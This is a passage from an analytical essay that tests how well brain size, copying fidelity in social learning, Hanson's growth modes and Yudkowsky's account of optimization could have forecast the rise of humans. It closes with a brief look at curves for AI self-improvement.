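EQ produces some odd rankings. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization*, a paper on dogs, lists EQs of 1.4 to 1.7 for gorillas and 1.6 for foxes. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that EQ ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order by cognitive ability. Part of the problem is that Jerison applied one formula to all mammals. PsyPost reports that Rob Barton and colleagues found very large animals had smaller brains than such a formula implies. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior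 in birds and mammals* rejects EQ altogether, partly because it pools groups of animals that differ too much.

An animal's EQ can also rise when its body shrinks. Marino and her colleagues compared early whales with the first toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins. Average brain mass rose only slightly, from 749 to 782 grams, while average body mass fell from 1,654 to 207 kilograms. The smaller bodies alone would have raised EQ about fourfold by Jerison's formula. Waugh and Thewissen think part of this increase came from earlier researchers estimating body mass differently for the older and younger fossils. They date the main early rise in EQ to about five million years before toothed whales appeared.

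### Which lineage was ahead

An observer might still have used EQ, for lack of a better measure. The table compares some dolphins with our own lineage. The body masses for hominins and humans are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Animal | When it lived | Brain | Body | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil dolphin | 14 million years ago | 1,344 cubic centimetres | 113 kg | 4.6 |
| Australopithecine | 3 million years ago | 450 cubic centimetres | 30 to 40 kg | 3.1 to 3.8 |
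| *Homo erectus* | from about 1.9 million years ago | 900 to 1,150 cubic centimetres | 55 kg | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Tucuxi dolphin | today | 688 grams | 42 kg | 4.6 |
| Human | today | 1,350 cubic centimetres | 65 kg | 6.7 |

In a piece by the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2014), an alien student lands on Earth two million years ago, looks for the animal with the biggest brain for its body, and finds dolphins and certain whales. The table supports this answer. Australopithecines fall below the dolphins, and *Homo erectus* is level with or above the highest-scoring living dolphins, so our lineage took the lead roughly two million years ago.

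The dolphins' earlier lead may have been narrower than these figures imply. Researchers estimate the size of a fossil brain from the volume of the skull cavity, which also holds blood vessels, membranes and fluid. Waugh and Thewissen found that these other tissues and fluid took up about 21 percent of the cavity in a beluga whale. If we subtract the same share from the fossil dolphin's cavity, its EQ falls to 3.6, within the range for australopithecines. But living dolphins have EQs above 4 even when researchers weigh their brains directly.

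Dolphins would also have led on EQ at a cut-off of ten million years ago. Marino and colleagues found that dolphins and their close relatives had reached almost the full modern range of EQ by about 15 million years ago, and that their average has not changed significantly since. By raw brain size, whales or elephants would have led at either date.

By 100,000 years ago, humans had one of the highest encephalization quotients of any animal. But Neanderthals had brains of about the same volume, so an observer could not have told from brain size which species would spread across the planet.

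The observer might have done better by looking at which groups' brains were growing. Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, compared 511 living and fossil species and estimated how fast brain size had risen in each group, after allowing for body size.

| Group | Rise in log brain size per million years |
|---|---|
| Monkeys and apes | 0.0160 |
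| Camels and llamas | 0.0130 |
| Lemurs and their relatives | 0.0090 |
| Horses | 0.0086 |
| Toothed whales | 0.0060 |
| Dogs, bears and their relatives | 0.0043 |
| Cattle, deer and other ruminants | no significant trend |
| Cats and their relatives | no significant trend |

Monkeys and apes rank first on this measure, but camels and llamas rank second. The measure also uses many living species, so an observer three million years ago could not have made quite the same calculation. Shultz and Dunbar found that brain size had increased faster in taxonomic groups where more species live in stable social groups. That would have given the observer another reason to watch apes, though all the living camels and horses in the sample are social too.

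Even in hindsight, hominins share an unusual trait with cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises). Hawks's *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals* describes an analysis in which these were the only two branches of mammals with an overall negative relationship between body size and brain size.

### What extending the trend would have predicted

An observer could have ignored other animals and extended the hominin trend. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review, the earliest hominins had brains of around 350 cubic centimetres about seven million years ago. Australopithecines had reached 450 by three million years ago, a rise of 29 percent in four million years. If growth had continued at that rate, hominins today would have brains of about 540 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a gorilla's, but the actual figure is about 1,350.

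A more recent trend would have given an even lower forecast. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, divides the record into four phases:

| Period | Hominin brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago | Roughly static |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | Rising |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago | Roughly static |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago | Rising |

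Researchers disagree about how smooth this growth was. Püschel and colleagues think it sped up. They found only a shallow rise in *Australopithecus africanus*, a faster one in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis*, and the fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) likewise finds that growth accelerated and that our exceptional brain size is recent. The 2023 review argues instead that brain size often did not change, both in particular regions and across Africa, Europe and Asia. On either account, an observer three million years ago would have had little sign of what was coming.

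Püschel and colleagues say their result fits a feedback process in which larger brains made culture, technology or language more useful, and these in turn favored larger brains. Such feedback could explain the acceleration, but it would not have shown up in a trend measured before it began.

An observer who had guessed that hominin brains would triple would still have needed a reason to expect a larger-brained ape to develop technology. Living animals could have provided some support for that expectation. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) describes a link between brain size, tool use and innovation in both birds and primates, so a larger-brained ape should use more tools and try more new things. It does not follow that its descendants would keep adding to those inventions, since dolphins have had large brains for about 15 million years without doing so.

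Brain size is not a reliable sign of technology among hominins either, since *Homo floresiensis* had a small brain and made tools. *Homo naledi*, a southern African species with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, lived at the same time as Neanderthals and possibly the first *Homo sapiens*, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Someone who had correctly predicted that hominin brains would grow would have been wrong to assume that this would happen in every surviving species.

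### Counting neurons instead

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks the number of neurons is a better measure than brain size. She dissolves brain tissue into an even mixture and counts the cell nuclei in a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer.

She argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In rodents, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons, so a brain ten times heavier has only about four times as many neurons. In primates, such a brain has about ten times as many. By her calculation, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, while a primate brain with that many would weigh about as much as ours.

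An observer who knew this would have had good reason to take apes more seriously than their brain size alone would justify. Counting cortical neurons would have ruled out elephants. An elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as ours, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

It might not have ruled out dolphins. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) estimates that the long-finned pilot whale, a large member of the dolphin family, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex. That is more than twice Herculano-Houzel's figure for humans, though the two counts used different methods. Marino gives a cortical area of about 3,745 square centimetres for cetaceans and 2,275 for humans, but the cetacean cortex is 1.3 to 1.8 millimetres thick, compared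 with 3 millimetres in humans. Multiplying area by thickness gives 490 to 670 cubic centimetres for the cetacean cortex and about 680 for ours. An observer who didn't know which of these measures mattered could not have told which animal was ahead.

An observer who looked at neuron counts might even have predicted that hominin brains would stay small. If the number of neurons rises in proportion to volume, an australopithecine had about 29 billion. Herculano-Houzel estimated that a billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so a brain with 57 billion more would need roughly another 340 a day. In 2012 she and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo argued that apes eating raw food do not have enough hours in the day to feed both a large body and a brain like ours. They thought cooking removed this limit, but an observer three million years ago had no reason to expect cooking.

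### How copying errors limit culture

*Social learning* is learning from other animals or from what they make. *Transmission fidelity* is how well information is preserved when one individual learns from another. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists changes that may have raised this fidelity in early humans, including attending to the same object as someone else, understanding what others think, tolerating their company, and using language.

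To see why fidelity matters, suppose a skill passes down a line of learners, each of whom copies it correctly with probability *p*. Let *E* be the expected number of copying attempts up to and including the first failure.

1. There is always at least one attempt.
2. With probability *p* it succeeds. The next learner is then in the same position as the last, so we expect *E* more attempts.
3. Therefore *E* = 1 + *pE*, which gives *E* = 1/(1 − *p*).

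| Chance of copying correctly | Expected attempts up to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

The step from 90 to 95 percent comes from *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Copying becomes only slightly more reliable, but the skill lasts twice as long, so learners have more time to improve it. If one successful copy in twenty includes an improvement, a line of learners with 90 percent fidelity adds an average of 0.45 improvements before it breaks. The average rises to 0.95 at 95 percent fidelity and about 5 at 99 percent.

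A skill passed along a single line of learners is easily lost, but in a group, several animals may learn from the same one. If two animals try to copy each performer, the skill tends to spread whenever *p* is above 50 percent, because each performer then produces more than one new performer on average. Simple skills can therefore survive even when many attempts to copy them fail.

A small difference in copying accuracy can determine whether a complicated skill survives. Suppose a skill has a hundred steps and a learner must get every one right. If learners copy each step correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance of copying the whole skill is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each performer has two learners, each produces only 0.73 new performers on average, and the skill dies out. At 99.5 percent per step, the chance of copying the whole skill rises to 61 percent, each performer produces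 1.21 new ones on average, and the skill tends to spread.

Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 model of a group's culture. In it, skills appear when animals invent them, modify them or combine existing ones, and disappear when copying fails. Small increases in copying fidelity produced much more cumulative culture, and fidelity mattered more than how often animals invented something new. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* argues that if copying is poor, each learner has to reinvent much of a skill, and the time this takes limits how much culture a group can hold.

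Experiments with people support the model. Researchers have asked chains of volunteers to make paper planes, hand-axes or baskets, each learning from the one before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), improvements are more likely to accumulate when volunteers can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger. People can improve a design without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions. The volunteers already had human brains and language, so the experiments are better evidence that fidelity matters than that an ape could achieve it.

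### Why accumulation is rare

If accurate copying is so valuable, more animals should have evolved it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson addressed this in a 1996 paper on why culture is common but cumulative cultural evolution is rare. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accurate copying has a cost, such as a larger brain.
2. It brings a large benefit only if there are skills around that an animal could not easily work out alone.
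3. Such skills build up only where many animals already copy accurately.
4. So the first accurate copiers pay the cost and get little in return, and natural selection tends to remove them.

The argument is persuasive if accurate copying has no other use. A species could get past the barrier if the ability also helped it in another way, such as predicting what rivals will do.

A simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* illustrates the barrier. When most of the simulated animals began by learning from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of social learning passed 85 percent. When most began by learning alone, which is more realistic, the threshold rose to nearly 100 percent. These figures may be too high, because the simulation's design makes it hard for social learning to evolve.

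An observer who understood this argument would have had reason to expect most social learners to develop no further. To identify the exception, the observer would have needed to know how accurately each species copied and what else its copying ability was useful for.

### Animals that learn what they did not invent

Social learning is widespread among animals. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (2023) gives examples from chimpanzees, Japanese monkeys, killer whales, bottlenose dolphins, chaffinches and a reef fish called the French grunt. According to the paper, human culture differs in being cumulative.

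In 2024 two experiments showed that other animals can learn skills they had failed to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts. To get one, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

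Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. To open a box and reach sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Bees in untrained colonies failed to open the box, even with up to 24 days to try. The researchers trained demonstrator bees by giving them an extra reward for the first step. Five of the 15 bees that then spent time with a demonstrator learned to open the box without the extra reward.

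A bumblebee has only about a million neurons, so an animal doesn't need a large brain to learn something it failed to invent. But in both experiments, humans designed the solution and trained the first animal to use it. The experiments show that chimpanzees and bees can learn such a skill from others, but not that they would have built one up themselves.

There is also some evidence that animals build on what they learn from each other. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014), baboons had to reproduce patterns of squares on a touchscreen, and each baboon's answers became the patterns for the next. The patterns became more regular and easier to copy as they passed from baboon to baboon. Homing pigeons also find more direct routes over several "generations" when experienced birds fly with new ones. According to *Cumulative route improvements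 spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024), many researchers count this as a simple form of cumulative culture. The paper reproduced the effect in simulated navigators that had no sophisticated communication or thought.

The number of false alarms among these animals depends on how cumulative culture is defined. If any improvement across generations counts, pigeons have it, and an observer who expected cumulative culture to transform the planet would have been wrong about them. They probably don't have it if improvements must keep building on one another without an obvious limit, because a pigeon's route can't get shorter than a straight line.

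### What the stone tools would have shown

Stone tools give a rough date for the change in hominins. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the separate procedures needed to make tools from archaeological sites spanning 3.3 million years. The comparison tools, made by apes, by people with no training and by random flaking, took between one and six procedures.

| Age of the tools | Procedures needed |
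|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years | 4 to 7 |
| Less than 600,000 years | 5 to 18 |

Until 1.8 million years ago, then, making the tools took no more procedures than an untrained person could manage. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins probably relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago. Cumulative culture may have begun earlier, since skills in hunting, cooking or basketry could have accumulated without leaving a trace in the stone tools. The number of procedures is also an indirect measure, because a tool that takes few procedures may still be hard to make.

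An observer three million years ago who looked only at tools would therefore have seen nothing that an unusually clever individual couldn't have invented alone. The observer could have found out more by watching hominins make the tools, for instance whether the young learned by close imitation. We can't recover that evidence now.

### Ngo's question

Ngo was responding to Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, who had argued that chimpanzees lack our abilities mainly because evolution was not selecting for them. Ngo replied that people can also overlook simple and powerful changes. He suspected that we would not have "predicted huge fitness gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees" before seeing any examples of such learning.

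An observer could have made part of the prediction without evidence from humans, by working out from the formula 1/(1 − *p*) that skills last much longer as copying approaches perfection. Ngo's question is also stricter than the test requires, because birds and other animals were almost certainly learning from one another long before three million years ago.

But a skill can last longer without becoming more useful. Suppose the best way to crack a nut takes three steps, and an ape can find it alone in an afternoon. Perfect copying would save the ape only that afternoon. To predict huge gains, the observer would have needed to know that there were long series of improvements to find, each making the next more valuable. No animal had yet found such a series. Ngo therefore seems right to doubt that an observer could have predicted the size of the gains, even if the observer could have predicted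 their direction.

Ngo's own estimates are further evidence of how hard the forecast was. He considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills, and gives each a rough probability of being the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful to animals with less general and social ability | 40% |
| Evolution does not select for them directly in such animals | 45% |
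| They are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

These explanations would have led to different forecasts. The observer should have watched for rising general ability if the skills were not yet useful, or for a change in social life that rewarded sharing information if evolution was not selecting for them. Even in hindsight, Ngo can't choose between the explanations with any confidence, so an observer at the time would have struggled to say which ape to watch, or when.

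### Scoring the two concepts

An observer could not have used either concept to predict when the transition would happen. Hominin brains were barely growing three million years ago, and the arithmetic of copying doesn't determine when a species will copy well enough. An observer who waited for brains to grow would have seen a signal about two million years ago, and one who waited for complex tools would have seen a signal about 600,000 years ago. Both signals came long before farming, so they might have been useful warnings, but part of the change had already happened by then.

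Social learning is a better guide than brain size to how large the transition would be. Extending the trend in brain size gives 540 cubic centimetres instead of 1,350, and implies nothing about technology. The argument about copying fidelity implies that a species with good enough copying could make tools that no member could have invented alone, which is half of the target claim, but it doesn't imply that the species would spread across the continents.

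Before counting false alarms, we have to adjust the claim for dolphins, which can't live on a continent however intelligent they are. The original wording is fairer to elephants, which live on land. A comparable claim for dolphins would be that one species will live in every ocean, as killer whales already do, and make tools that no member could have invented alone.

The test also requires a probability. One way to get one is to assume that any lineage with an EQ of at least 3 has the same chance of fulfilling its version of the claim in each period of three million years. By the cut-off, dolphins had gone about four such periods without doing so, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(4 + 2), or about 17 percent, for the next period.

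The 17 percent forecast depends little on brain size. Laplace's formula gives 50 percent before any cases are counted, so the 17 percent mostly reflects how few cases we counted. If we treat ten lineages of dolphins as separate, the figure falls to 1/42, or about 2 percent. Either way, the rule gives dolphins the same chance as hominins. Requiring hands would exclude the dolphins, and an observer could have defended this condition without hindsight, since an animal needs some way to grip a tool. But monkeys and other apes also have hands, and crows can grip tools with their beaks.

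The rule that social learners tend to take over would have produced many more false alarms. If a hundred lineages had been social learners for ten periods of three million years each without taking over, Laplace's formula would give each lineage about a 0.1 percent chance of taking over in the next period. That is no better than the rival in the earlier scoring example, which gave hominins 0.1 percent without using any concept. The numbers of lineages and periods are invented, but a realistic count of songbirds, whales and monkeys would not be small.

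A narrower rule, that species take over once they copy complicated skills accurately, would probably have avoided most of these false alarms. It is also the rule most vulnerable to hindsight bias. Nobody can now measure how well hominins copied three million years ago, so there is no way to tell whether the rule would have picked them out.

At a cut-off of 100,000 years ago, the narrower rule would have worked much better. By then hominins had tools that took up to 18 procedures to make, and no other group of animals made anything similar. But the tools that no individual could have invented already existed, so only the spread across the continents was left to predict. The rule would also have flagged Neanderthals, who made complex tools too but were extinct 60,000 years later.

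## The test applied to economic growth and optimization

The test applied to brain size and social learning can also be applied to growth and optimization, the concepts Hanson and Yudkowsky relied on. Growth is easier to start with because Hanson had published figures for it.

### Hanson's growth modes

A *growth mode* is a period in which a measured quantity grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, so that each doubling takes about as long as the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the past two million years as a short series of such modes. The figures below come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

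Nobody recorded economic output for most of that time, so Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked out output from population. This is reasonable for most of history, when people lived close to subsistence and extra output mainly fed extra people. The series has 54 data points, but only two come from before 10,000 BC. These are populations of about 10,000 in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about one every 220,000 years.

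Hanson placed the growth of animal brains before these modes. He cited estimates that the mass of the largest animal had doubled every 70 million years, and that brain size relative to body mass^(2/3) had doubled every 50 million. In a million years, brain size therefore gains two-thirds of 1/70 of a doubling from the growth in body mass and 1/50 from the growth in relative brain size. The total is 0.0295 of a doubling, or one doubling every 34 million years.

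He fitted two models to the output data. The *sum model* adds up separate exponentials. The *overlap model* combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is just their sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, as when two ways of life compete for the same land, and an *a* near 0 makes it very gradual, as when each helps the other. The best fit was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson preferred the overlap model, which gave these results:

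| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Industry has such a late date because the switch from farming is very gradual in the model. World output was doubling only about every 15 years in 2000, which Hanson attributed to the switch still being under way.

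To forecast how fast the next mode would grow, he assumed that its speedup would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those speedups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To forecast when it would begin, he assumed that industry would multiply output about as much as an earlier mode had. Industry had already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming had, so on those two comparisons the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Assuming that industry would last for 16 doublings, as the brain mode had, gave 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

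The three speedups are similar in size, which is some evidence that these transitions belong in the same category. But the similarity depends on the overlap model. The sum model needs two terms for the industrial era, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and its speedups are about 148, 267, 15 and 4. With speedups that varied, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The overlap model's squared error was only 8.5 percent smaller, which is weak grounds for choosing between such different forecasts.

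Hanson's forecast also changed as he revised his work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he wrote that the data "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

### Withholding the data

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data from before 1900 and forecasting the growth of world output over the next century. Output rose by a factor of 37, compared with forecasts of 35 from the sum model and 22 from the overlap model. The overlap model's forecast was low mainly because it now put the switch to industry at about 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concluded that the method is worse at estimating dates than growth rates.

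The years since 2000 provide another test. The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy reports that the world produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000. Hanson's fitted figures imply that output would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in the sum model and about 2.7 in the overlap model. So the sum model has done better in both tests, although the forecast of a two-week doubling time comes from the overlap model.

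These tests began when industry was already growing, so they show how well each model projects a mode that has already started. To find out whether the method can forecast a new mode, we have to hide that mode completely. In the next table, we do this with the overlap model's figures.

| Cut-off | Earlier speedups | Forecast doubling time | Fitted doubling time | Forecast start | Fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
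| 3 million years ago | none | none | 224,000 years | none | 2 million BC |
| Just before farming | 152 | 1,500 years | 909 years | AD 1.6 million | 4856 BC |
| Just before industry | 152 and 246 | 6.0 or 3.7 years | 6.3 years | AD 3200 or 9700 | AD 2020 |

Three million years ago there was only one growth mode on record and no speedup, so the method could not have forecast the next mode. An observer could only have extended the trend in brain size, which implies that the largest animal brain would be 6 percent bigger today than it was then. That projection does not indicate whether a toolmaking species would spread across the continents.

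The method can first make a numerical prediction just before farming. Dividing hunting's doubling time by the one speedup known by then predicts a doubling time of about 1,500 years for farming, which is too long by a factor of only 1.6. The method fails badly at predicting the date, because if hunting had lasted for as many doublings as the brain mode, farming would not begin until about 1.6 million years from now.

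Applied just before industry, the method forecasts a doubling time of 4 to 6 years. This is close to the fitted figure, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. Recent doublings have taken 15 to 19 years, so the forecast is too short by a factor of 2.5 to 5. It is still far better than extending the farming mode, which in 1700 would have implied growth of 26 percent by 2000. Hanson wrote that his own forecast might sound too fantastic to take seriously, except that similar forecasts before the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic. The table supports this claim for farming and industry.

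This test is generous, though, because the doubling times come from a fit to the whole record, and a hunter would have had no reason to divide the past into these modes. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, which would explain the long waits. But an observer would have had to know that size to predict when the faster mode would begin.

The method doesn't help with false alarms either. Hanson pointed out that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, and almost always slow down once the size of the whole limits them. A new mode is the rare exception. Looking back, he found a possible early sign of industry in scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Someone living in 1750 would have had to pick out journals from everything else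 that was growing quickly.

### Whether brains and output belong in one series

The forecast for farming depends entirely on the brain mode. Without it, the first recorded speedup is farming itself, so the method can't produce a numerical forecast until just before industry.

Hanson acknowledged that brain growth "isn't directly comparable" to growth in world output, but he included it because it seemed to be the growth that mattered before humans spread. He wrote that an economy of humanlike creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

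This reason is sensible in hindsight, but it doesn't fit the series, which tracks the largest brain of any animal. Humans have never had the largest brain, so an observer following the series would have watched whales instead. The conditions about land and hands rule out whales, but someone who already knew about humans chose those conditions.

We can check how much the choice of quantity matters by replacing brain size with each of the two trends from which Hanson calculated its growth. Relative brain size, which doubled every 50 million years, gives a forecast doubling time of about 1,000 years for farming. The mass of the largest animal gives about 720 years. Both are closer to the fitted 909 years than the forecast from brain size. Body mass has no obvious connection to farming, so luck may explain much of the method's success with that trend.

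Hanson's critics also question the extrapolation itself. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of using his growth modes to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. Clearly nobody should do this, but we can only know that by thinking about what bombs do. In the comments, someone who appears to be Hanson replies that critics call his rates arbitrary but offer no other way to estimate rates. That is a fair complaint about the critics, but it doesn't make his rates more reliable.

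Economic history may be a single process rather than a series of separate growth modes. Open Philanthropy describes it as growth that gets faster as the economy gets larger. Hanson fitted the simplest curve of this kind, but it reached infinite output in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with under 2 percent for his own models. A population curve published in 1960 also reached infinity, on 13 November 2026, a date the paper called doomsday. Later researchers have added corrections for the recent slowdown in population growth.

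The early data are too poor for a better fit to show which description is right. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built a model of this kind noted that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if the modeler doesn't specify how the errors behave.

### Yudkowsky's account of optimization

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was graphing the wrong quantity. He wanted to measure how well a process searches for good designs, which he expected to affect output and population only indirectly.

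In a June 2008 post that he and Hanson reprint, Yudkowsky defined the power of an optimization process as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If we jumbled the atoms of a car at random, we would almost certainly not get anything that could carry a passenger. A process that reliably produces cars is therefore doing a lot of searching, and so is natural selection, which reliably produces organisms that are good at reproducing.

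Yudkowsky then distinguished the search process from the designs it finds. A cat, for example, is a design far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it. New designs made other designs possible, so life became more complex, but the cycle hardly changed. He counted sex, cells and DNA among the few exceptions. He saw the same pattern in human history, where each discovery helps with the next but the brain making the discoveries stays the same. An AI that could redesign its own way of searching would break this pattern.

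In November he split the speed of a search into three factors:

- **Slope:** how many better designs lie close to the current one, and how much better they are.
- **Resources:** how much the searcher has to work with, such as the number of animals in which a useful mutation could appear.
- **Efficiency:** how much search the process gets out of a given amount of resources.

Useful mutations appear sooner in a larger population. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population. If so, a population of a million would evolve only twice as fast as a population of a thousand.

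Feedback matters because efficiency can itself improve. Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to a worker pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the speed rose in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. He expected that if an AI used its output to improve itself, its improvement curve would be "either flat" or explosive, depending on whether the AI was above a threshold.

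Suppose each improvement leads to *r* further improvements of the same size. If *r* is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself, and then progress stops. If *r* is 0.9, the total is ten. Once *r* reaches the threshold of 1, the total has no limit. The outcome depends on the value of *r*, which the theory doesn't provide.

### What the parts would have revealed before humans

Yudkowsky claimed that a causal model built from known parts can predict a whole that nobody has seen. An observer three million years ago could have known the relevant parts: natural selection preserves improvements but produces them slowly, animals learn quickly but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and some animals copy others. If an animal's discoveries could outlive it and others could add to them, the result should combine the speed of learning with the permanence of genes.

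That correctly predicts something new and requires no earlier transition. So Yudkowsky's claim holds up for the direction of the change, but much less well for its size, its date, and which lineage would produce it.

The account is compatible with very different estimates of how much faster designs would improve. An ape can learn a new way to get food in a day, while Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything. Two hundred ape generations of 20 years each come to 4,000 years, or about 1.5 million days, so an observer might have expected designs to improve a million times faster. That estimate would have been far too fast, since stone tools became only slightly more complex over more than two million years. The Believer's estimate in Yudkowsky's dialogue was far too slow.

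The account gives no date, and Yudkowsky explained why one would be hard to find. A change that will speed up evolution a thousand generations later can spread by natural selection only if it also helps its bearers within a generation or two. An observer would therefore have had to predict which small, immediate advantages would happen to lead to cumulative learning.

To pick out the right lineage, the observer should have looked for an animal that could invent many kinds of things and pass them on for others to improve. Yudkowsky excluded cats, bees and beavers on these grounds, so the criterion would have raised few false alarms. But as far as anyone knows, hominins did not meet it three million years ago either, so the observer could not have used it to single them out then.

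An observer therefore couldn't have derived a probability for the target claim from the account. Yudkowsky himself wrote that his view supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, such as that things should speed up, and not quantitative ones, such as that a doubling time should halve. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could work out in advance how long an AI would take to solve particular problems.

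One of Yudkowsky's arguments also fails the test's rule on evidence. He was answering the objection that each gain in intelligence could require exponentially more work than the last. He replied that natural selection had worked on hominins at a roughly constant rate and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain. In a later summary of his views, he read the growth of hominin brains as evidence that extra brain became increasingly useful, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. Three million years ago that growth had barely started, so the observer could not have used it as evidence.

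### What would count as failure

Hanson tried to derive testable predictions from Yudkowsky's account. He took it to imply that growth sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and less still with everything else. He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, threadlike bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and many-celled animals. At most two of the five belonged in the middle group and none in the top one, though he granted that the record is poor. Growth had also sped up by similar amounts with humans, farming and industry, although under this ranking it should have sped up much more with humans. He found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers.

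Yudkowsky replied that it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, and that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. For example, a new kind of wolf that is 20 percent better at hunting but uses 10 percent more energy could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before. Sex should make better designs spread faster, but this may not be visible in fossils. Yudkowsky added that an innovation could be huge without changing the search process.

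The wolf example is a good reason not to judge designs by counting animals. But if changes to the process of search need not produce visible speedups, and large speedups can have other causes, the historical record can hardly count against the account. Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speedup. Yudkowsky held that the historical record reflects a process of search that hardly ever improves itself, and that we should expect much more when it does. This may be true, but if so, history contains little evidence for it.

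The account rules out some outcomes. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster than ours made slower progress than human engineers. The equivalent before humans would be an animal that built on learned designs but improved them no faster than natural selection improves bodies. The makers of early hand-axes might look like such a case. Yudkowsky could answer that they did not yet have language, and so were not building on one another's designs. Nobody could tell whether that answer was a sound defense or an excuse unless a rule for which animals count had been fixed beforehand. The claim that progress will be flat or explosive has the same weakness, because its defender can always say that an animal that made no progress was below the threshold.

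Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still (MIRI, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, 2013). The report is about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky proposed writing these returns as mathematical curves, so that each side could state which curves it thinks history has ruled out.

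A simple family of curves shows what this would involve. Suppose a mind's ability *I* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *I*ᵏ, with time in arbitrary units.

| *k* | Time for the first doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

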